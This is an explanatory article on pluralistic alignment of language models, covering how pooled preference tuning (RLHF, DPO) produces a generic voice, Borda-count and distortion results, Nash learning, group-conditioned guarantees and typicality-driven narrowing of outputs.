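# Pluralistic alignment of language models: why it is hard to steer away from a generic collective voice

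## How a chat model comes to have one voice

Pluralistic alignment means designing language models to serve people with different values and preferences, rather than one average person. It is needed because developers tune each chat model on the pooled judgements of many people. The tuned model then defaults to a generic voice, writing in much the same style and with much the same content whoever is asking.

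Suppose two employees each ask a chat model for an email to a supervisor requesting more time on a project. One normally writes two blunt lines with no greeting, while the other writes long, chatty messages and apologises a lot. If neither mentions style, both get nearly the same draft, with a courteous opening, a tidy reason, an offer to discuss it and thanks. Both will probably rewrite it. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) also use email as their example in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, because the email a person prefers depends on their style, the task and the reader. Pooled tuning, by contrast, gives outputs that "align with no one in particular".

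### The training steps

In pretraining, the first stage, developers adjust the model's weights until it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text by many authors. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) points out that this training objective favours giving each continuation about as often as it occurs in the text. A pretrained model therefore carries many voices, roughly in proportion to how much each kind of writer has put on the internet.

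Developers do not want to release that mixture unchanged. For example, a model should know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). All training after pretraining selects from what the model can already write, and it selects for style as well as truth.

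In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of today's chat models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to some 13,000 prompts (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). Much of the example text now comes from other models. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open training recipe from Amazon, used about nine million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human writing. Several of those datasets contain answers generated by models such as DeepSeek-R1, so the new model imitates text whose style earlier tuning had already shaped.

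People then compare the model's answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and each pair in the ranking counted as one comparison. To save money, usually only one contractor judged each comparison, although contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. For most prompts, the data therefore record one person's judgment and not whether others would have agreed. Ouyang and colleagues also told contractors to reward epistemic humility, meaning a readiness to admit uncertainty, and they suspect that this partly explains why the model hedged on simple questions.

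A reward model, a model trained on human comparisons to score how good an answer is, turns these verdicts into numbers. It usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the chance that a person prefers one answer to another:

$$P(x \succ y) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

*x* and *y* are two answers to the same prompt, and the utility *u* is how much the person values each one. The function σ converts any number into a probability, so equal utilities give 50%. The sharpness β sets how reliably the person chooses the answer they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculate that β is about 4.6 for someone who has a 1% chance of picking the worst answer over the best. With the same β, a utility gap of 0.5 gives a 91% chance of choosing the better answer.

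Standard training applies this formula for one person to everybody at once. Developers search for the single set of scores, *r*, that makes the pooled comparisons most likely, with β folded into the scale of the scores. The score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is asking. If most contractors liked the courteous email, it scores higher for the blunt employee as well. Gölz and colleagues call the person whose utilities would best explain the pooled data a "mythical user". They show that maximising this score without further constraint amounts to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks options by the share of comparisons they win. Sorensen and colleagues object that the method treats differences between people as noise around an average, when those differences are themselves information.

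The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a name people also use loosely for the whole sequence. Developers tune the model to score highly under the reward model, with a penalty for straying from the reference model, which is the model as it was before preference tuning:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x)\,] \;-\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

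Here π is the set of probabilities that the model in training gives to the possible answers to a prompt, and π_ref is the same for the reference model. The left-hand term is the average reward of the answers the model in training produces. The right-hand term is the KL penalty. It multiplies the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π_ref, by a weight λ that sets how strongly the model is penalized for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on text like its training text, and without the penalty the model in training can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

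The exact solution to this objective multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r(x)/\lambda}$, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write a courteous email and a blunt one, and the courteous one scores one point more. With λ at 1, the tuned model writes the courteous email about 2.7 times as often as the blunt one. With λ at 0.2, it does so about 148 times as often. A mild average preference can therefore make the output almost uniform, and the degree of uniformity depends on λ as well as on the people who supplied the comparisons.

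Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, optimises the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the exact solution so that the ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the reference model's probability stands in for the reward. Developers can then train directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Each update raises the probability of the better answer and lowers that of the worse one, and it has the most effect on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order. (The β in their paper is the penalty weight, written λ here, and not the sharpness β in the Bradley–Terry formula.) DPO is simpler to run than RLHF, and the analysis by Gölz and colleagues treats the two as equivalent. It keeps the pooled comparisons and the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it still tunes the model to the mythical user.

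Current pipelines have more stages than this. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the usual ingredients, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes DeepSeek-R1 as going through imitation and reinforcement twice. Much of the reinforcement now uses rewards that a computer can check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and these depend little on taste. Chang and colleagues left RLHF until last, after seven other stages, and used it for open-ended quality, which no such test can settle. For that stage they used a ready-made open reward model and collected no comparisons of their own. Some developers replace most of the human verdicts with a model's. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, as described in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people write a list of principles and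 a language model does the judging. Neither a ready-made reward model nor a model judge makes the score depend on the individual user, and if anything, both put more steps between the model being trained and the people whose judgements count.

### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic, each requiring different behaviour. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented figures, 50% of people want a broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep access as it is.

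Under Overton pluralism, one answer sets out the range of reasonable views on a question. The reply on car-free streets would present all three positions. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. Someone has to decide which answers meet this standard, and deciding badly produces false balance.

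Steerable pluralism means the model faithfully takes on a stated perspective when asked. If a user asks for an answer that puts access for people with limited mobility first, the model reasons from that priority throughout its reply. A change in the answer doesn't show that the model has done this faithfully, since it can respond to the name of a group with a stereotype of it. Developers also have to decide which perspectives the model should decline to adopt.

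A model with distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. Over a thousand runs, about 500 replies would favour broad expansion, 300 exemptions and 200 no change. No single reply can show whether a model has this property. Distributional pluralism suits researchers who want to pilot a survey or simulate a population, but it suits customer support poorly, because companies want tight control over what the model answers there. Such a model also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to how common they are, unless developers filter them out.

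One model may not be able to represent a population's views in every way at once. For example, a model that lists every position in every reply cannot also give each position on its own as often as the population does.

### Personalisation, and whose preferences count

Personalisation means fitting a model's answers to one individual, and writers disagree about how to classify it. Ziems and colleagues treat it as a form of steerable pluralism, with the user's own values as the perspective. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring problem, because success at one does not imply success at the other. The email case supports keeping them apart. If a model has learned to write exactly like the blunt employee, we still don't know how it treats anyone else. And a model that produced blunt and chatty emails in the same proportions as the whole workforce would be well calibrated to the workforce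 but would regularly give each employee the wrong kind. The techniques overlap a great deal, though, and the same prompt or reward model may serve both purposes.

*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) also distinguishes calibrating a model to a population from modelling a specific person. It argues that much of the work on individuals copies surface features, such as writing style, and leaves out the stable values behind a person's choices. Style may be most of what a user wants in an email, but it is clearly not most of what they want in career advice.

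Anyone who claims that a model is aligned has to specify whose preferences define success: those of a person, a subgroup, a country or a whole population. Agreement at one level can hide failure at another. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two equal-sized groups, in which 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' rates still chooses A half the time overall, as the population does, but is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Dividing people into finer groups does not always help, because each group then has fewer respondents from which to estimate its views.

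Ouyang and colleagues were unusually open about whose preferences InstructGPT reflected. The contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The researchers wrote the instructions and decided borderline cases. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom the company had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

### What there is to work with

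The lightest way to tailor a model is few-shot prompting, which means putting examples in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The blunt employee could paste in three old emails. Each would be a demonstration, meaning a text the user wrote or edited that serves as an example of what they want. Developers can also train on demonstrations. They often do this by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one user or task, while keeping the main model fixed. The most common kind of adapter is LoRA.

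Researchers mostly report success as a win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one method's answer is preferred. A win rate of 50% means that the two methods are preferred equally often, so the figure is hard to interpret unless the opponent is named. Because human raters are slow and expensive, many studies use an LLM judge, a language model that rates or compares answers. In one benchmark used by Chang and colleagues, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4 and picks the winner. Such a judge has itself been through preference tuning, so it may be poorly suited to deciding whether an answer suits one unusual person.

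Ouyang and colleagues thought it impossible to train a system that suits everyone's preferences at once, and suggested models that different groups could prompt or fine-tune for themselves. Even with such models, somebody has to choose a default voice for people who give no instructions.

Fitting a model to a single person's style is difficult because there is too little data. According to Shaikh and colleagues, ordinary fine-tuning requires around a thousand examples, and estimating reward well requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of comparisons. An employee who wants to stop rewriting drafts is unlikely to write a thousand sample emails first. Ziems and colleagues note that a model trained on only the few existing examples may overfit, learning incidental features of those texts along with the person's style.

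## What happens when many people's preferences are pooled into one reward

Pooling makes up for the shortage of data about any one person by using every contractor's comparisons to fit the same reward model, but the model's input doesn't identify who made each comparison. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell use "hidden context" to mean anything that influenced a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input. For pluralistic alignment, the judge's identity matters most. The term also covers differences in instructions, as when some judges rate helpfulness and others harmlessness, and inconsistency in one person's choices.

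Their example is an assistant that helps high-school students with college admissions. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, and some of the answers mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something else, so the tuned assistant mentions the grant less. High-income students gain a little, while low-income students may never learn how they could afford college. To put invented numbers on it, suppose that 80% of customers are high-income and lose 1 point each when the grant comes up, and that the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then raises the average by 3.2 points, yet it loses 80% of the comparisons. The reward model cannot learn to mention the grant only to those who need it, because family income is not among its inputs. (Reward models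 conditioned on the user, which a later section covers, supply that kind of input.)

### Why the fitted reward follows the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to data with hidden context ranks answers by the Borda count, the voting rule that the previous section introduced. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Fitting raises an answer's reward when the formula predicts too few wins for it, and lowers the reward when the formula predicts too many. It stops when the two sides of this equation match for every answer *x*:

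$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(y))\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[P(x \succ y)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the Borda count, the share of comparisons that *x* actually wins against a random rival *y*. The left-hand side is the share that the fitted rewards predict. Every answer is compared with the same pool of rivals, so an answer with a higher reward has a higher predicted share. Since the two sides are equal, the rewards rank the answers in the same order as the Borda counts.

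Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda count in a form that shows what information is lost. If each judge always chooses the answer with the higher utility, the Borda count amounts to taking an answer's percentile among each judge's utilities for all the answers, then averaging over judges. A student whose place at college depends on the grant therefore counts no more than someone who finds the information mildly interesting, provided both rank the answer equally high. This is not always a fault, because, as the researchers point out, catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

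Pooling does little harm to the ranking when disagreement acts like random noise of the same kind on every answer, because the fitted reward then orders answers by their average utility. The blunt and the chatty employee from the previous section don't disagree in this way, since each likes exactly the emails that the other dislikes. The paper constructs a case in which the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair, but the fitted reward still gets part of the order wrong, so the problem isn't only that majorities outvote minorities.

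The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. Halpern and colleagues survey what goes wrong when these conditions don't hold. An answer's Borda count depends on which other answers are in the pool, and answers sampled from a language model tend to be similar. Adding ten paraphrases of one answer can change the rewards of all the others, even though nobody's preferences have changed. One remedy gives less weight to answers that have many similar ones in the pool, but someone then has to decide when two answers count as similar. A real reward model also scores every answer with the same set of weights, so it can rank an answer below one that every judge likes less.

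Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before they fit the reward. According to Halpern and colleagues, this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority. Taking the vote first discards the size of each majority, so a 51% majority counts the same as a 99% majority.

### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can give a terse, middling or detailed answer to a question. 40% of its users prefer the terse answer, then the middling one, then the detailed one, and another 40% have the reverse order. The remaining 20% like the middling answer best and the other two equally. Each person gets a utility of 1 from a first choice, 0.2 from a second or tied choice and 0 from a last choice.

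| Answer | Utility to terse fans (40%) | Utility to detailed fans (40%) | Utility to middling fans (20%) | Average utility | Wins against a random rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 45% |
| Middling | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Detailed | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.44 | 45% |

The middling answer beats the terse one with 60% of the votes, which come from people who like the detailed answer best and people who like the middling one best. It also beats the detailed answer with 60%, this time with votes from the terse answer's fans and its own, so it has the highest Borda count. But it has the lowest average utility, because most of those votes come from people who only mildly prefer it to the alternative.

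The fitted reward is about 0.41 points higher for the middling answer than for either of the other two. If the reference model writes all three equally often and λ is 1, the tuned model gives the middling answer 43% of the time. If λ is 0.1, it gives that answer 97% of the time.

Users lose in two ways. First, the model settles on the wrong single answer, which gives them an average of 0.08 less than the 0.44 they would get from either the terse or the detailed answer. Second, everyone gets the same answer. Giving each user their favourite would raise the average to 1.0, which is 0.56 above the best single answer. A better voting rule can recover at most the 0.08 lost by choosing the wrong answer.

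Halpern and colleagues report the classic criticism that the Borda count favours bland options that most people find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate. This is one explanation of the generic voice, but it applies only to questions on which preferences are spread roughly this way. The next section covers measurements of how similar models' answers are.

The comparisons in this example would look exactly the same if every user picked the middling answer over either rival 60% of the time and had no preference between the other two. For that population, the middling answer would be right. Anonymous comparisons are not enough to distinguish the two cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from such data, however much there is.

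Asking each person for two comparisons helps distinguish the divided population from the uniform one. Everyone in the divided population who chooses terse over middling also chooses middling over detailed, while only 60% of such people do in the uniform population. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of types. They also mention response times, which give some information about how strongly a person feels.

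The example's result depends on its assumption that people always choose by their ranking. If they choose with a sharpness β of 4.6, as in the previous section, the middling answer wins only 49% of its comparisons, and terse and detailed share the highest reward. The detailed fans, who slightly prefer middling to terse, now choose it only 72% of the time, while the terse fans, whose preference is strong, follow theirs nearly always. Inconsistent choices therefore carry some information about how much people care. At a β of 10, this signal is weaker, and the middling answer again has the highest reward, winning 55% of its comparisons.

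Pooling also gives judges a reason to lie. If the terse fans and the detailed fans all claim to like the middling answer least, it wins only 20% of its comparisons, and the terse and detailed answers tie for first place at 65%. If the tie is broken at random, each of these fans has an even chance of getting their favourite answer, which raises their average payoff from 0.2 to 0.5. Both camps have to lie for this to work, because if only one does, the other camp's favourite wins.

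In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) argue that standard RLHF largely sidesteps the question of how to combine conflicting preferences. They assume that utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and study methods under which nobody gains by lying about their preferences. One such method is random dictatorship, which draws a person at random and follows that person's ranking. Applied to the three answers, it gives the terse one 40% of the time, the detailed one 40% and the middling one 20%, for an average utility of 0.424. This is distributional pluralism, but it doesn't match answers to people, so someone who prefers terse answers still gets a detailed one 40% of the time.

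### Detecting disagreement

A developer might at least want to know which answers people disagree about. For this, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each answer a spread of scores instead of a single one. The spread stands for the range of utilities the answer has as the hidden context varies. In one version, the reward model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation *s* for each answer, and the formula for a comparison becomes

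$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{s_x^2+s_y^2}}\right)$$

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. When verdicts on an answer conflict in ways that its text does not explain, training can fit them by widening its spread. More data doesn't remove the spread, because it reflects conflicting verdicts and not a shortage of them.

The same outputs give a summary figure for a whole dataset, *r*², which is the share of the variation in utility that the text of the answers explains. The rest is attributed to hidden context. The researchers tested this measure on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which judges rated half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. *r*² was 0.89 for the model trained on one half and 0.77 for the model trained on the other. It fell to 0.53 when they combined the halves without labelling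 which instruction had applied, so the method detected the conflict without labels. But this conflict was between two sets of instructions, so the test doesn't show how well the method detects differences in people's values. The method also can't separate disagreement between people from inconsistency within one person, because both widen the spread in utility.

One way to handle a wide spread of scores is to rate each answer by a point near the bottom of its spread. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into harmful replies. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of these prompts. Rating answers by the low point reduced this to 13%, while accuracy at predicting which reply judges found more helpful fell from 68% to 66%.

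On matters of taste, the same caution would make a model blander. In the example above, the middling answer gives every user at least 0.2, while the terse and detailed answers each give 40% of users 0, so the cautious rule picks the middling one. The paper also suggests that developers read the answers with the widest spreads. This suits pluralistic alignment better, because those answers show which questions a model could handle by asking what the user wants or setting out several views.

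### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss from pooling as distortion. A policy is the set of probabilities with which a model gives each possible answer. They take the policy with the highest average utility, which a developer could find only by knowing everyone's utilities, and divide its average utility by that of the policy the method produces. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take over all possible populations, so a perfect method scores 1. In the three-answer example, the ratio for always giving the middling answer is 0.44 to 0.36, or about 1.22. Because the benchmark is one policy for everybody, distortion leaves out the much larger gap between 0.44 and 1.0.

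Their bounds keep the 0-to-1 scale for utilities and assume that everyone chooses with the same β and that the total number of comparisons is unlimited. If each person contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

This is about β/2 when β is large, and about 2.53 when β is 5.

The proof uses a population with two groups. A small minority gets a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from all the others. The majority gets 0 from the special answer and a tiny utility, say 0.01, from each of the others. With β at 5 and a minority of about 2.5%, every comparison splits exactly 50:50, so the data can't be used to tell which answer is special. Yet the special answer has an average utility of 0.0247 and the others 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. This happens because the function σ is steep near zero and then flattens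 out. A utility gap 100 times as large moves a person's choice only about 40 times as far from 50:50, so strong preferences count for less than they should.

If each person provides more comparisons, this proof stops applying, but only to methods that track who made which comparisons. The bound still holds for any method, including RLHF, that avoids answers that would lose a majority vote against every alternative.

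RLHF does worse than the general bound. Without a KL limit on how far the tuned model may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large. It is at most the square of the expression above, which is about 6.4 when β is 5.

A KL limit makes the worst-case distortion much larger, growing exponentially in β. Gölz and colleagues show this with three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Most people love *c*, get a little from *a* and get nothing from *b*, while a tiny minority loves only *b*. Nearly all the comparisons involve *c*. Because of the minority, *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does, so the reward model scores *b* above *a*. This mistake would be harmless if the tuned model could write *c*, but the reference model almost never does, and the KL limit keeps the tuned model from learning to. Training therefore moves nearly all the probability from *a*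 to *b*, which almost nobody wants. If developers choose pairs for comparison in a way that makes some pairings much more likely than others, distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of β.

Newer work makes this look less alarming. In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues analysed RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme rewards before the model is tuned. They traced the exponential growth to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference model writes. In a representative range of KL penalties, distortion grows roughly as β times a measure of that mismatch. When the two sets of answers have the same distribution, distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor. The paper's summary concludes that diverse preferences alone do not usually cause RLHF to break down, and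 that the loss is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

How well the two match depends on where the developer gets the comparisons. A developer who collects comparisons of the reference model's own answers is close to the favourable case. One who takes a ready-made reward model, as Chang and colleagues did for Rufus-Air, relies on comparisons collected for another purpose, so the two may not match.

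### Nash learning, a game between two policies

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Because the model doesn't place all the answers on one scale, it can represent a group in which most people prefer *a* to *b*, most prefer *b* to *c*, and most prefer *c* to *a*. Such a cycle can arise even when each person's own preferences are consistent.

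The preference model then referees a game. Two players each choose a policy, each policy writes an answer, and a player's payoff is the chance that a random person prefers that player's answer. The method looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

This policy is a Nash equilibrium because when both players use it, neither can gain by switching. No other policy beats it more than half the time. In training, the model writes one answer to each prompt, an opponent writes another, and the preference model's estimate is the reward. The opponent is either a blend of the current model and its starting version or a running average of past versions.

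Munos and colleagues illustrate the benefit of Nash learning with three answers and three groups of people of nearly equal size, whose combined preferences form a cycle. RLHF always gives the same answer, but a tiny change in the groups' sizes can switch it to a different one. Nash learning gives each answer about a third of the time, and these probabilities change only slightly as the sizes change.

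Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of Nash learning exactly equals the lower bound, about β/2, whatever the reference model, the KL limit or the choice of pairs. This is because the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every permitted policy, including the unknown best one. Converting that result into a bound on average utility introduces one factor of about β/2. RLHF compares its policy with the best one only through their results against other answers, so the factor appears twice in the corresponding proof. For a β of 4.6, the guarantee for Nash learning is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

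Nash learning's better guarantee does not produce a better result for every population. In the three-answer example, the middling answer beats each rival by 60% to 40%, and Halpern and colleagues note that an answer which beats every rival by majority takes all the probability in the unregularised game. Nash learning would therefore give everyone the middling answer too, with the same average utility of 0.36. When majorities run in a cycle, it mixes answers, but at random rather than by matching them to users. The original paper's experiments used a summarisation task judged by another language model, so they could not show whether Nash learning served different kinds of people better.

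All of these bounds describe worst cases, in populations constructed to make a method fail, and the analysis covers only a single prompt with a fixed list of answers. They don't show how much utility a real chat model loses. They also measure only average utility. An answer worth 2 to everybody has the same average as one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest, so a method can score perfectly while one group does much worse than another. Max-min training, described in a later section, instead optimizes for the worst-off group.

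### Guarantees for overlapping groups

A chat service often knows something about its users from their settings, custom instructions or past conversations, so it need not use the same policy for everyone. In October 2026, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth extended the results on Nash learning to such services in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. In their simplest example, there are two equally common types of user and two answers, each of which suits only one type. The best single policy achieves an average utility of 1/2, while a policy conditioned on the user's type can achieve 1.

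If groups don't overlap, a developer can run Nash learning separately on each. But a user may be over 60, a parent and an expert at once, and can receive only one answer. The developer could treat every combination as its own group, but *K* groups produce up to 2^*K* combinations, or about a million for 20 groups, and most would have very little data.

Brodkey and colleagues propose keeping one policy for each group and giving each user a weighted mix of their groups' policies. Each new comparison updates the policies and weights of every group that the person who made it belongs to. With enough data, the method meets the distortion bound of about β/2 for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group. The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, though it also grows as the smallest group shrinks. When nearly all members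 of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows the model to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

They tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, in six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age, expertise and having children. The algorithm saw one simulated comparison per person, and the researchers measured utility with held-out ratings. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning on the pooled population. Serving the four coffees at random gave 1.12, which was also better than pooled Nash learning. Pooled Nash learning had raised average utility overall but lowered it for several groups. These runs assumed that people always choose the coffee they rated higher. The theoretical bound is infinite in that case, so actual losses can be far smaller than the worst case allows.

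In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 adopted sixteen invented personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The worst-group figures were 1.07 for the new method and 1.36 for pooled Nash learning. The researchers did not tune a language model in either test. They used a short, fixed list of options in both, and chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

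Group membership helps only as far as it predicts what people want. Brodkey and colleagues prove that when membership reveals nothing about preferences, no method can guarantee better than the original bound of about β/2. Even when membership is informative, some members are badly served if the model has no other information about them. If nine in ten people in a department want terse answers and the tenth wants detailed ones, the best single answer has an average utility of 0.9 but a utility of 0 for the tenth person.

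## How training narrows a model's answers, and how narrow they are

A tuned model can give uniform answers even when its users don't disagree. Suppose everyone who asks for a joke about coffee would be equally happy with any of a hundred jokes. Pooling their preferences does no harm, because there is no disagreement to hide. The model may still tell the same joke nearly every time if the people who compared its answers preferred jokes that sounded familiar.

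Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They cite psychological findings as a reason to expect it: people tend to like what they have met before and to judge easy-to-read text as truer and better. A better voting rule than the Borda count would not remove the bias, because the raters share it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that more comparisons would not remove it either.

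### How a taste for the familiar sharpens a model

To put the bias into the training objective, Zhang and colleagues need a measure of how typical a text is. They use the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives it, since pretraining fits that model to a very large body of ordinary text. The reward for an answer *x* is then

$$r(x) = u(x) + a\,\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$$

where *u* is how good the answer really is, and *a* is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, which the first section gave, takes three lines:

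$$
\begin{aligned}
\pi^{*}(x) &\propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\; e^{\,r(x)/\lambda} \\
&= \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\; e^{\,u(x)/\lambda}\; e^{\,(a/\lambda)\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} \\
&= \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)^{\,1+a/\lambda}\; e^{\,u(x)/\lambda}
\end{aligned}
$$

The sign ∝ means the results still need rescaling to add up to one. The last line follows because $e^{c \log p}$ equals $p^{c}$. Training therefore raises the reference model's probabilities to a power greater than one, which shifts probability from rare answers to likely ones.

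For example, the reference model might give three equally good answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Because the answers are equally good, the factor containing *u* cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. If *a*/λ is 2, the power is 3, and cubing the probabilities gives 0.125, 0.027 and 0.008. After rescaling, they are about 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. The most common answer was 2.5 times as likely as the least common before training and is nearly 16 times as likely afterwards. Without any bias, the three answers would have kept their original probabilities.

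Raising probabilities to a power has the same effect as lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most likely outputs. In theory, a temperature of 3 would restore the original shares in this example. But it would also divide the exponent *u*/λ by three, which would bring back some of the bad answers that training had made unlikely.

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. In these pairs, people tended to rate an answer as more helpful if a pretrained model gave it a higher probability. The estimate of *a* was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one pretrained model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

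This is good evidence that *a* is above zero, but it doesn't show how much narrowing the bias causes. The researchers fitted *a* to the average log-probability per token, while the derivation uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so we can't put their estimates directly into the exponent. Two equally correct answers may also differ in clarity, and if clear writing tends to be predictable, some of the apparent preference for familiar text is actually a preference for clarity.

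### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training, called verbalized sampling. The user asks for several answers together with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. If tuning has pushed the model towards its most likely response, a request for one joke will tend to produce the same joke each time, whereas the most likely response to a request for a distribution of jokes is itself a spread of jokes. The researchers argue that this spread comes close to the one the model learned in pretraining.

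One of their checks used US states. Models asked directly for a state kept returning a few names, such as California and Texas. Claude Sonnet 4 was asked instead for a distribution over states, and its average over ten trials was close to how often each state appears in a public collection of pretraining text.

Tests of verbalized sampling on creative writing measured diversity with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts have little in common. Diversity is one minus the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. Verbalized sampling raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level produced by a direct request. Writing quality fell somewhat with the basic version of the prompt, mostly in smaller models, but not with a version that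 asked the model to reason first.

It is less clear whether asking for probabilities helps. People rated how different the jokes in each pair were, from 1 to 4. Jokes from direct requests scored 1.83, those from a plain request for five scored 2.93, and those from verbalized sampling scored 3.01, so the list accounted for most of the gain. For poems, the plain list helped less (1.90, 2.07 and 2.39). *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) later found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers, or worse. When GPT-4o could give up to 50 answers to simple questions, it covered 89.8% of the possible answers with the plain request and 84.3% when also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, asking for probabilities raised coverage by about one percentage point.

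Either kind of request would give the blunt employee from the first section five emails to choose from, one of which might be blunt. The model still has no way to pick out the one the employee wants. Its spread of answers also reflects how often each kind appears in pretraining text, which is not the same as how many users want it.

### Where in training the variety goes

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024), the source of the three forms of pluralism described in the first section, also includes an early comparison of models before and after alignment. It used a personality questionnaire and survey questions that people in several countries had answered. On both, the models came closer to the human distribution of answers before alignment than after. The aligned models usually put nearly all their probability on one or two options. The models tested, including the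 first LLaMA, are now several generations old.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), Lake, Choi and Durrett found a gain alongside that loss. They asked Llama 2 yes-or-no questions on which sources conflict, five times each. The pretrained model mostly argued one side in each reply. After alignment, the chat version more often presented both sides, which increased Overton pluralism, but its five replies were more alike, which reduced distributional pluralism. That may well be an improvement for someone who asks a contested question once. It doesn't help someone who wants a coffee joke or an email in their own style, because those requests don't have two sides to present.

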